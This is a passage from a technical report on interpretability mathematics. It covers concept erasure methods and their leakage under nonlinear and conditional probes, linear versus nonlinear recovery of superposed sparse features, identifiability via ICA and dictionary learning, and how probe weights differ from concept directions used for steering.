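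Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's activations for the biographies. After erasure, linear models predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the more common gender. But classifiers with four to eight possible answers, trained to leak gender as much as possible, recovered it almost perfectly. An ordinary profession classifier might leak much less, since in the yes/no experiments, classifiers trained only to tell two professions apart leaked far less than those trained to leak.

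### Nonlinear probes after erasure

Recent experiments leave little doubt that nonlinear probes can recover linearly erased concepts. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased facial attributes from the activations of four image models. On new pictures, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, give a minimal example in which a curve still separates two classes of two points each after LEACE.

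Methods designed to stop nonlinear probes have often failed to do so fully, too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared how well several of them erased gender from representations of biographies and dialect from representations of tweets. In their main comparisons, the most thorough of the earlier methods still left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 points above chance.

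Some of those methods map the activations into a much larger set of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this guarantees independence only if the new features are approximately Gaussian, which is the same assumption that linear erasure needs for the original activations.

A more direct approach is to make the classes' whole distributions match. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a projection that minimizes a measure of the distance between the projected class distributions. The measure is zero only when the distributions are identical. An approximate match can leave a small difference in means, so they also offer a version that applies a form of LEACE first. In the one-coordinate example with unequal spreads, the only projection that achieves a perfect match deletes the coordinate.

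Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress the activations and another to rebuild them from the compressed version plus the label. They penalise any dependence between the compressed version and the label. After erasure, they could predict gender with about 56 per cent accuracy, roughly chance, and professions with 74 per cent accuracy, against 61 per cent for the best competing method.

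The proof that nothing else is lost assumes that the concept is independent of all other information in the activations. Gender and profession are not independent in the biographies, so the proof does not strictly apply there, although simulations suggest that small violations of the assumption do little harm.

These erasers pass a test when the probes used in it fail to find the concept in the erased activations. A different probe might still find it. Belrose and colleagues note that activations could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe could detect.

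A concept that survives linear erasure only in the spread of a coordinate may not matter if the network uses concepts only linearly. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggest that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary.

I think it is plausible that networks use only linearly available information for many concepts, but this does not follow from how they are built, because each layer includes a nonlinear function. One unit can output x when x is positive and another can output −x when x is negative, with each outputting zero otherwise. Their sum is |x|, which is all the next layer needs in the example. The scrubbing results show that language models depend on linearly available information about parts of speech, but the models might also use the same information in another form.

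The reply is also weaker for networks that are still learning. Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to give every class of pictures the same mean, then trained image classifiers on the pictures, and found that this slowed learning without preventing it. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, warn that if an eraser stays fixed during training, the encoder can move private information into directions the eraser does not remove, so they refit the eraser every five passes through the data.

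### When the erased concept is associated with another label

Even for linear probes, equal means over all inputs do not imply equal means within a subgroup. He and colleagues study this problem for hospitals that share activation vectors instead of X-ray images. The recipient is allowed to predict a diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), W. The sensitive label, Z, is whether the image shows a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

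Tubes are common among patients with a collapsed lung, so anyone who knows the diagnosis (W) can guess fairly well whether a patient has a tube (Z) without seeing the activations (x). He and colleagues call this imputation, and no eraser can prevent it. Conditional leakage is any additional information about the tube in the activations, and it exists when x and Z are dependent given W.

They prove that an eraser cannot guard a yes/no label both overall and within each value of an associated yes/no task label, unless it removes the linear signal for the task. To see why, let

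β = P(W=1 | Z=1) − P(W=1 | Z=0),

and suppose that x linearly guards Z within each value of W. The mean of x then depends only on W. Averaging over the diagnoses in each group gives

E[x | Z=1] − E[x | Z=0] = β × (E[x | W=1] − E[x | W=0]).

If x also guards Z overall, the left side is zero. So either β = 0 and the labels are not associated, or both diagnoses have the same mean activation and no linear probe can find the diagnosis.

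The right side is the same product as in the proof of weak transitivity, with average activations in place of probabilities. He and colleagues also prove a version for full independence, which is weak transitivity with a binary third variable. They relate this version to a known conflict between two definitions of fairness. The link to weak transitivity is this report's addition.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 10 per cent of patients without a tube, so β = 0.8. Let x = W − 0.8Z plus independent noise, where W is 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and Z is 1 for patients with a tube, and both are 0 otherwise. The mean of x is 0.1 with or without a tube, so a linear probe for tubes fails. But among patients with the same diagnosis, x is on average 0.8 lower for those with a tube.

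In this example, erasing the tube also makes treated patients look healthy to a linear probe. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube average 0.2, barely above the 0 of patients with neither, while patients with an untreated collapsed lung average 1.

### The chest X-rays and the faces

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 3,196 of them, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253, so β was about 0.77. They used three separate groups of patients to fit the erasers, train the probes to detect tubes, and test those probes. The main image model was RAD-DINO, which its developers had trained on other chest X-rays.

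They tested LEACE and their own variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). TC-LEACE removes the covariance between x and Z within each diagnosis but keeps the covariance that comes from the diagnosis itself. With yes/no labels, it removes at most two directions. The hospital can apply it to a new image without knowing the diagnosis. All the scores in the table are AUCs.

| What the probe predicts | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
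|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the activations pass two common checks. A linear probe for tubes scores exactly 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit the eraser. On new patients, the best probe scores 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But within a diagnosis, probes still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771, above the 0.578 that the researchers set as the limit for noise. A hospital that relied on the first two checks might wrongly conclude that the activations reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

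LEACE also lowered the linear diagnosis probe's AUC by 0.176. About three-quarters of that loss came from comparisons between patients with different tube status, as in the example where treated patients looked healthy. TC-LEACE reduced the loss to 0.042 while leaving about the same leakage within each diagnosis. Nonlinear probes could still recover tube status after either eraser was applied.

Part of the linear leakage after LEACE could come from estimation error, since an eraser equalises the means exactly only on the data used to fit it. To test this, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same activations that they then released. A linear probe given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The theorem's effect is therefore real in these data, but its linear part is modest.

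The X-rays provide only one pair of labels, and each test group contained 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. For a broader test, the researchers used CelebA, which has 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, of which 85 had enough pictures, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. They erased one attribute of each pair from four image models and treated the other as the task.

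After LEACE erased an attribute, probes could still detect it among pictures with the same task label, with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90. Between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of the original conditional leakage remained, most of it nonlinear. For the image model CLIP, a linear probe given the task label scored 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the one-third of pairs with the strongest association.

The benefit of TC-LEACE was also concentrated in that third, where it removed about two-thirds of the loss in comparisons across groups. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the researchers' significance test after correction for multiple comparisons. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because there is little conflict to resolve when β is near zero.

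Conditional leakage does not require an association. If x is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits W and Z, x reveals Z only when W is also known.

The results of He and colleagues complicate the use of erasure to find out what a model depends on, though they do not discuss this use. Erasing tubes damaged the linear prediction of a different label. If a language model gets worse after a researcher erases a concept, the cause may be the loss of something correlated with that concept. The random directions that Belrose and colleagues used as a control do not rule this out, because random directions have no particular association with anything.

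### Task labels with three values

The two kinds of guardedness need not conflict when the task label has three values. The counterexample is derived here because He and colleagues consider only yes/no labels. It uses the previous section's probabilities of bad, mixed and good verdicts, with and without an exclamation mark.

Let x be 0, 1 or 2 for bad, mixed and good reviews, plus noise that is independent of everything else. Its mean for reviews with an exclamation mark is

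0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1,

and for reviews without one it is

0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.

So x linearly guards the exclamation mark, both overall and within each verdict, where x varies only because of the noise. The two labels are associated, and a linear probe can still predict the verdict because the mean activations for the three verdicts differ. These conditions could not all hold if the verdict were a yes/no label.

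x still contains some information about the exclamation mark, because it varies slightly more in reviews that have one. But the neuron in the previous section's counterexample was fully independent of the exclamation mark, both overall and given the verdict, so the version of the theorem for full independence also fails.

Both examples depend on the value for mixed reviews lying exactly halfway between the other two, but an eraser can create that coincidence. Suppose the three verdict means form a triangle in activation space, and the activations already guard the exclamation mark within each verdict. Then reviews with and without an exclamation mark differ in mean only along the line from the midpoint of the "bad" and "good" means to the "mixed" mean.

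Removing that direction guards the label overall. It also removes one of the two dimensions in which the three verdict means differed, leaving them at different points on a line. For a yes/no task label, the two means differ in only one dimension, so removing it leaves no linear signal for the task.

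## Reading sparse features from a superposition: theorems on linear and nonlinear recovery

A linear probe with enough data beats a constant guess whenever the class means differ, but sometimes only barely. The improvement can easily be this small when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature shifts the average activation, but the other active features also shift the activation x, and the probe has to separate their effects using one weighted sum. How well this works depends on how many features are active at once and which ones occur together.

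### The model x = Af

In the superposition model x = Af from the first section, column a_i of the matrix A is the direction feature i adds to x. There are more features than dimensions (m > d), but at most k features are active on any input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made this picture popular in interpretability by training small networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and reconstruct it. When the features were dense, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them than there were dimensions, with some interference between them. The feature directions often formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

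In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger networks also combine features by addition. They added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture showing both. Ten further examples gave the same result, but adding the raw pixels did not work. The test was small, but it supports the additive model as a starting point.

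### How sparsity restores a unique solution

A researcher who knows A and x and wants to find f has fewer equations (d) than unknowns (m), so infinitely many lists of feature values fit. For example, the three arrows from the first section, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three features leaves x unchanged. If only "mentions a bridge" is active, at strength 1, the true values are (1, 0, 0), but (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) give the same x.

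She therefore needs a rule for choosing among the solutions. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This rule is linear, because a fixed matrix turns any x into the chosen solution, but it spreads one feature's activity over all three features. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) is (1, 0, 0), which is correct. No fixed matrix can carry out this second rule, called ℓ1 minimisation or basis pursuit.

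For sparsity to single out one solution, no two k-sparse lists may give the same x. If two did, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and A would map it to zero. The restricted isometry property excludes this by requiring A to roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines it, A has the property for sparsity s and constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Af‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

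for every s-sparse f, where ‖f‖ is the ordinary length of f. If this holds for s = 2k with δ below 1/3, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse f exactly.

Random matrices have this property with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k), according to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010). The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose which k features are active. This theory, called compressed sensing, began as a way to reconstruct signals from few measurements. Klindt and colleagues plotted the limit d = k log(m/k) for the widths of several well-known models, leaving out constant factors. With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, the formula allows about 545 features to be active at once.

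### The extra cost of a linear readout

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes linearly represented features as "linearly accessible". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that linear accessibility is a stronger property than linear representation. Linear representation means x = Af. Linear accessibility also requires each feature to have a probe vector b_i such that b_i·x is within ε of f_i for every k-sparse f with entries between −1 and 1.

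| Readout | Order of d | Value for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear (ℓ1 minimisation), sufficient | k log(m/k) | 920 |
| Linear, necessary | k² log(m/k) / log k | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 138,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, including the dependence on ε. Even with a linear readout, the number of features can grow exponentially with d if k stays fixed. A linear readout mainly limits how many features can be active at once, because d has to grow almost with k² rather than with k.

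The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses nearly orthogonal vectors. Garg and colleagues fill A with random entries of 1/√d and −1/√d and read each feature along its own direction, so b_i = a_i. The overlap a_i·a_j is then the average of d independent random values, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The probability that its absolute value exceeds a small number μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m² pairs, so when d is of order (log m)/μ², probably no overlap exceeds μ in absolute value. Setting μ = ε/k then limits the total interference from k active features to ε.

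To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues study the m × m matrix BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is b_i·a_j, the response of probe i to feature j. Showing that some directions in A must be close together would not be enough, because b_i may differ from a_i and can even be almost orthogonal to it. An accurate readout needs diagonal entries near 1 and small entries elsewhere. But the activations have only d coordinates, so the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d.

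1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only very small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains an interfering pair, in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a dot for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every group of m/(4k + 1) dots contains a line, and Turán's theorem implies that such a drawing has at least 2km lines. With m probes in total, some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
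3. At least k of those 2k responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features at full strength pushes the probe's error above k × ε/k = ε.

The bound also holds for binary features when each probe's output only has to be above a threshold if its feature is active and below it otherwise. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the probe doesn't change this, because it only moves the threshold.

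### A million features, a hundred of them active

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the figures of 920 and 20,000 to argue that a typical 4,096-dimensional layer is wide enough for nonlinear recovery but far too narrow for linear recovery. The theorem does not quite establish this, because it requires ε to exceed √5 k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.24 for these numbers, and a probe that always answers zero is never off by more than 1. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in k of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features.

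A cruder argument, not taken from the paper, does cover these numbers. Suppose that every feature can be read to within ½. For any probe, the 100 largest responses to other features must then add up to less than ½ in absolute value, since some input activates exactly those features with the worst possible signs. All its other responses are below 1/200. Dividing each row of BᵀA by its diagonal entry makes the diagonal 1 and at most doubles the other entries, so the squares in each row add up to less than 102. For any matrix, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. Therefore

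(10⁶)² ≤ d × 102 × 10⁶,

and d is at least 9,800. A layer with 4,096 dimensions is indeed too narrow, although the margin is smaller than the figure of 20,000 suggests.

How many dimensions are sufficient is also uncertain. With the constants from the proof and ε = ½, random directions would need about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature. A structured set of directions needs only 160,801. In this construction, each feature has its own quadratic polynomial modulo the prime 401, whose 401 points are marked on a 401 × 401 grid. The feature's direction is the grid written as a vector, with equal values at the marked points and zeros elsewhere. Two different quadratics share at most two points, so the overlap between their directions is at most 2/401, and 100 active features cause total interference below ½.

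### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

These requirements all cover every possible combination of 100 features, including combinations that may never occur in text. The next calculation, also not from the literature, compares a typical combination with the worst one.

Suppose a million features have random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and each feature is read along its own direction. The overlap of two such directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. If a feature and 99 others are active at strength 1, and the others contribute to its readout with random signs, most of the interference cancels, leaving a standard deviation of √99/64, or about 0.16. If the 99 others are instead those whose directions overlap most with the first one, all with the same sign, their overlaps average about four standard deviations. The interference is then about 99 × 4/64, or six times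 the signal.

The same probe on the same layer can therefore be nearly perfect or useless, depending on which features occur together. Neither A nor the number of active features determines the probe's accuracy.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a theorem about the typical case. If we fix the active features first and then draw the directions at random, all m features can be read to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

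d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

and the activations contain no other noise. The required width now grows with k rather than k². For a million features, 100 of them active, ε = ½ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a normal approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

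At 4,096 dimensions the guarantee does not apply, but individual probes still work well. Under the normal approximation, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags an inactive feature on about 0.07 per cent of inputs. But across a million features, that makes almost 700 false alarms per input, compared with 100 active features. A threshold of 0.7 gives about 4 false alarms and misses about 3 of the 100 active features.

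The score also depends heavily on the test set. Shi and colleagues show that when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readouts account for at most d/m of that variance on average, which here is an R² of 0.004. The score is this low because each feature is active on only one input in 10,000, while the interference is present on every input. If half of the test inputs contain the feature, as in many probing datasets, a linear readout of the same feature along the same direction has an R² of about 0.91.

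*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure of interference that accounts for co-occurrence. For yes/no features with directions of length 1, it multiplies the cosine similarity of two directions by the probability that both features are active. The measure is zero for features that never occur together, however similar their directions. This is reasonable for measuring the distortion of active features, but it leaves out false alarms. If two directions nearly coincide, the probe for one feature also responds when only the other is active.

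### Why a flat boundary can bend

Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a boundary that is flat in terms of f may not be flat in terms of x. We can check this with the three arrows. "Mentions a bridge" points along (1, 0), "is in French" along (−½, √3/2) and "contains code" along (−½, −√3/2). The features take values from 0 to 1, with at most two active at once, and the label is 1 when the bridge feature f₁ exceeds ½. The boundary f₁ = ½ is a flat plane in terms of f.

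If the text contains no code, f₁ = x₁ + x₂/√3. If it is not in French, f₁ = x₁ − x₂/√3. A single rule that covers both cases is

x₁ + |x₂|/√3 > ½.

Because of the absolute value, the boundary consists of two straight pieces that meet at 120 degrees. A linear probe can match one piece but not both.

Suppose the training texts never contain code. The probe can then learn x₁ + x₂/√3 and read the bridge feature without error. On a text that contains code and no French, the same formula gives f₁ − f₃, where f₃ is the code feature's value. If the bridge feature is 0.9 and code is 0.6, the probe outputs 0.3 and misses the bridge. This problem could not have been detected from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed similar failures in simulations with new combinations of features.

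A researcher who knows the three directions can avoid the error by finding any solution of x = Af and then applying one nonlinear step, subtracting the solution's smallest entry from all three entries. In the example, the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, −0.5, 0.1), and subtracting −0.5 gives the correct values, (0.9, 0, 0.6). This requires at least one feature to be inactive, because no decoder can distinguish three equally active features from none.

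### What success and failure mean under superposition

Shi and colleagues use a still smaller example to show that a feature can be present even when a linear probe scores low. Two independent features, each active with probability p, share a single dimension as x = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout of either feature has an R² of ½, however small p is. A decoder that estimates f₁ as x when x is positive and as zero otherwise errs only when both features are active, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 for p = 0.01.

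The limit of ½ applies to a linear readout of the feature's value. If the researcher only wants to know whether the first feature is active, she can threshold x at ½, and this linear classifier errs on one input in 10,000. So it makes sense to check whether a threshold is enough before taking a low R² as a sign that the layer stores a feature nonlinearly.

If a linear classifier fails too, the feature may still be recoverable by a nonlinear method that uses sparsity, or the layer may have merged inputs that differ in this feature. The probe's score is not enough to tell these cases from one where the layer never stored the feature.

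A successful linear probe shows that interference was small on the test inputs, but not that the feature is linearly accessible in the sense of Garg and colleagues, which covers every sparse combination. By the rank argument above, if a layer of 4,096 dimensions stores a million features and more than 64 can be active at once in any combination, the linear readout of some feature must be off by at least ½ on some input. But the argument does not identify which feature. A network could represent the probed feature in a dimension of its own and all the others in the remaining dimensions, and the probe would then work on every combination.

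The theorems also assume the best possible probe vectors, chosen with full knowledge of A. A probe trained on a few thousand examples may do worse, so its failure does not show that every linear readout would fail.

### Correlated features

The calculation for typical inputs treated overlaps as random, but networks may give similar directions to features that occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Related words formed clusters, especially when the layer was narrow or training penalised large weights. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to "December".

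The active features in a typical text then have overlapping directions, as in the worst case above, but the interference can help. If "December" is active, "Christmas" probably is too, so the "Christmas" probe's response to "December" is often correct. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear readout can recover overlapping features with little error, and nonlinear when only a nonlinear readout can. If correlations are so strong that all m features vary within d dimensions, a linear readout can be exact.

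Suppose, as an extreme case, that "Christmas" and "December" have equal variance and share one direction completely, so that x = f₁ + f₂. After we subtract the averages, the best linear estimate of either feature is x/2, with an R² of (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the features. If ρ = 0.8, the probe for "Christmas" has an R² of 0.9, even though the layer stores nothing that shows which word occurred when only one did.

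On new data where the words are uncorrelated but the averages and variances are unchanged, the same probe has an R² of 0.5. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer lines up with the signal when correlations change, and Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination a model may need to handle. To learn whether a layer distinguishes the two concepts, a researcher has to test the probe on texts that mention one without the other.

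## Which direction belongs to a concept: what can be identified under each assumption

The recovery theorems for superposition assume that the researcher knows the feature directions, the columns of A. In practice she has only the activations, and perhaps labels for one concept. If the features are Gaussian, she cannot find the directions from the activations alone. With labels for a concept, she can estimate both the representation vector, which the concept adds to the activations, and the probe vector, along which a linear probe best predicts the concept. These vectors can point in very different directions.

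### Why Gaussian features cannot be found without labels

Suppose a layer has as many features as dimensions, and the features are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to

exp(−(f₁² + … + f_d²) / 2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the features is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If R is a rotation matrix, Rf again consists of independent standard normal variables, and

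x = Af = (AR⁻¹)(Rf).

The columns of AR⁻¹ therefore explain the activations exactly as well as the columns of A, and more data cannot tell them apart.

The data do determine the covariance matrix, AAᵀ, but its principal directions, those along which the activations vary most, need not match the feature directions. Principal directions are always at right angles to each other, while feature directions can be at other angles. If one feature adds (1, 0) and another adds (1, 1), their directions are at 0 and 45 degrees, while the principal directions are at 32 and 122 degrees. Whitening the activations, so that they have variance 1 in every direction, removes even the information in the covariance matrix and leaves the round cloud.

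Gaussian activations are convenient for probing because zero covariance between their coordinates implies independence. But this property also means that the coordinates of whitened Gaussian activations are independent along every set of perpendicular axes, so independence cannot be used to identify which axes belong to features.

### Finding independent features that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the coordinates are independent. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every input lies at a corner of a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. These have zero covariance, but they are dependent because, for each input, exactly one of them is zero.

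An algorithm can find the right axes by measuring how far the data are from normal along each direction. In this example, the average fourth power of the coordinate along the direction at angle θ is 1 + sin²(2θ), which is 1 along either feature and 2 halfway between them. For a Gaussian cloud, it is 3 at every angle.

Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994. If A is invertible and the features are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, the activations determine A up to the order and scale of its columns. The proof uses a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich found separately in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both is Gaussian. After whitening, only a rotation or reflection remains unknown. If it does more than reorder the features and flip their signs, at least two features each contribute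 to more than one new coordinate. The new coordinates could then be independent only if those features were Gaussian, which the assumption of at most one Gaussian feature rules out.

A cell-microscopy experiment by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, suggests that real activations are far enough from Gaussian for ICA to find meaningful axes. They whitened a model's activations and rotated them either to the ICA axes or at random. They then trained decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, to detect whether an experimenter had altered a particular gene. On new batches of cells, the average AUC for each of the six genes was 0.023 to 0.043 higher with the ICA axes. If the activations had been Gaussian, the ICA axes would have been as arbitrary as the random ones.

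Results for a language model were weaker. Nelson and colleagues measured how closely the activations of one copy of Pythia-160M could be mapped onto those of a separately trained copy. The best rotation fitted to matched inputs gave a closer mapping than reordering the coordinates. ICA, which did not use matched inputs, achieved 25 per cent of that improvement.

### Finding sparse features

Comon's theorem requires independent features and no more features than dimensions. Correlated features like "Christmas" and "December" violate the first condition, and superposition violates the second. Sparse coding, or dictionary learning, relies on sparsity instead. It searches for a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each activation vector can be built from only a few of them.

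If only one of the three arrows from the first section is active at a time, every activation vector lies on one of three lines, and a scatter plot shows their directions. If two features are active at a time in a space with more dimensions, the activation vectors for each pair lie in a plane. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1.

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved a uniqueness theorem based on this idea in 2006. The activations determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns, if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent and the data contain at least k + 1 examples, in general position, of every combination of k features. For a million features with 100 active at once, there are about 10⁴⁴² combinations, so no dataset could meet the second condition. As the geometric argument suggests,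 later theorems require far fewer combinations, because the combinations only have to overlap in ways that isolate each feature.

The combinations of active features still have to vary. If two features always occur together, neither direction ever appears in the data without the other. Any two other non-parallel directions in the same plane would then explain the data equally sparsely, so no amount of such data can identify which two the model uses.

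Klindt and colleagues build on these results with a general method, which is to show that a network represents the underlying features linearly and then use sparse coding to recover them up to reordering. They also recount an early comparison on word vectors, in which people judged whether the words that scored highest on a dimension belonged together. Their precision was 92 per cent for sparse dimensions and 46 per cent for dimensions from singular value decomposition, which uses only second-order statistics like covariances. However, a uniqueness theorem does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the right dictionary, and in simulations algorithms often learn the wrong one.

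### Why probe weights differ from the direction a concept adds

Labels remove the rotation problem, because the difference between two class means is a definite direction even when the activations are Gaussian. But a probe's weights generally point in a different direction from the difference between the means.

Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5 within each class, and the concept raises the mean of the second coordinate by 1 while leaving the first alone. The difference between the class means is (0, 1). The best linear probe has the weights

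w = Σ⁻¹(0, 1) = (−0.67, 1.33),

so the first coordinate gets a substantial weight although its distribution is the same in both classes. As in the earlier example with correlation 0.8, the negative weight subtracts shared noise. This raises the accuracy from 69 to 72 per cent for equally common classes and turns the probe 27 degrees away from the concept's direction.

Statisticians call such a coordinate a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good predictor has to correct for age, so a reader of its weights might wrongly conclude that age affects the disease.

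A suppressor can even have the largest weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) analyses a case where one coordinate mixes a signal s with a distractor d and the other contains only the distractor. If the first is s + d and the second is 0.1d, the weights (1, −10) recover s exactly, and the weight on the coordinate without any signal is ten times larger in magnitude than the other.

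In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues addressed this problem in brain imaging by distinguishing a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. A probe's weight vector is a filter. They computed the pattern by multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data. As *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains, this product gives each coordinate's covariance with the probe's score.

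With equally common classes, the covariance matrix over all inputs in the two-coordinate example has 1 and 1.25 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Multiplying it by w gives

(−0.67 + 0.67, −0.33 + 1.67) = (0, 1.33),

which points along the difference between the class means. Sadeghi and Becker show that this holds whenever w is the exact covariance-corrected direction. For other filters it can fail. A probe that used only the second coordinate, with w = (0, 1), would have the pattern (0.5, 1.25), which wrongly gives the first coordinate a share of the concept.

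### Choosing between the mean difference and a probe

For some concepts, logistic probes and mean differences give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in two language models. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more.

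Sadeghi and Becker tested which directions are better for probing and which for steering in three language models. By increasing λ in their formula for the probe direction, they moved gradually from a covariance-corrected probe to the mean difference. They used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, which is added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They compared the steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

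The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, but the mean difference was better for steering. On questions with true and false answers, the best probe direction shifted the model towards the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, a direction between the two was 27 to 56 per cent more effective than the mean difference, but this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the probing and steering texts matched.

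These results fit the distinction between filters and patterns. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise reports that patterns estimate concept directions in image models better than classifier weights do. But the mean difference is not always closer than the classifier weights to the direction a concept adds. If x = Af, the mean difference is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's average between the classes. It therefore includes the direction of every feature correlated with the label.

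In the film reviews from the first section, "great" occurs in 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones. Suppose that positive sentiment and the word "great" add perpendicular vectors of length 1, and every direction has independent noise with variance 0.04. The mean difference is then the sentiment vector plus 0.6 times the "great" vector, which is 31 degrees from the sentiment vector. Within each class, the presence of "great" adds a variance of 0.16 along its own direction. The covariance-corrected probe divides the two components by their within-class variances, 0.04 and 0.20, which gives weights of 25 and 3 and a direction 7 degrees from the sentiment vector.

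Only the mean difference was exact in the two-coordinate example, but here the probe is much closer. Balancing the data so that "great" is equally common in both classes makes the mean difference exact here too, but a researcher can do this only for the correlated features she knows about.

### Nearly orthogonal and nearly parallel vectors

Representation and probe vectors can differ much more than in these examples, even when every feature is linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues point out that an accurate readout constrains only the products b_i·a_j, not the angle between two representation vectors or between two probe vectors.

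Their construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1: one vector c_i for each feature and two extra ones, a* and b*. It then sets

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*.

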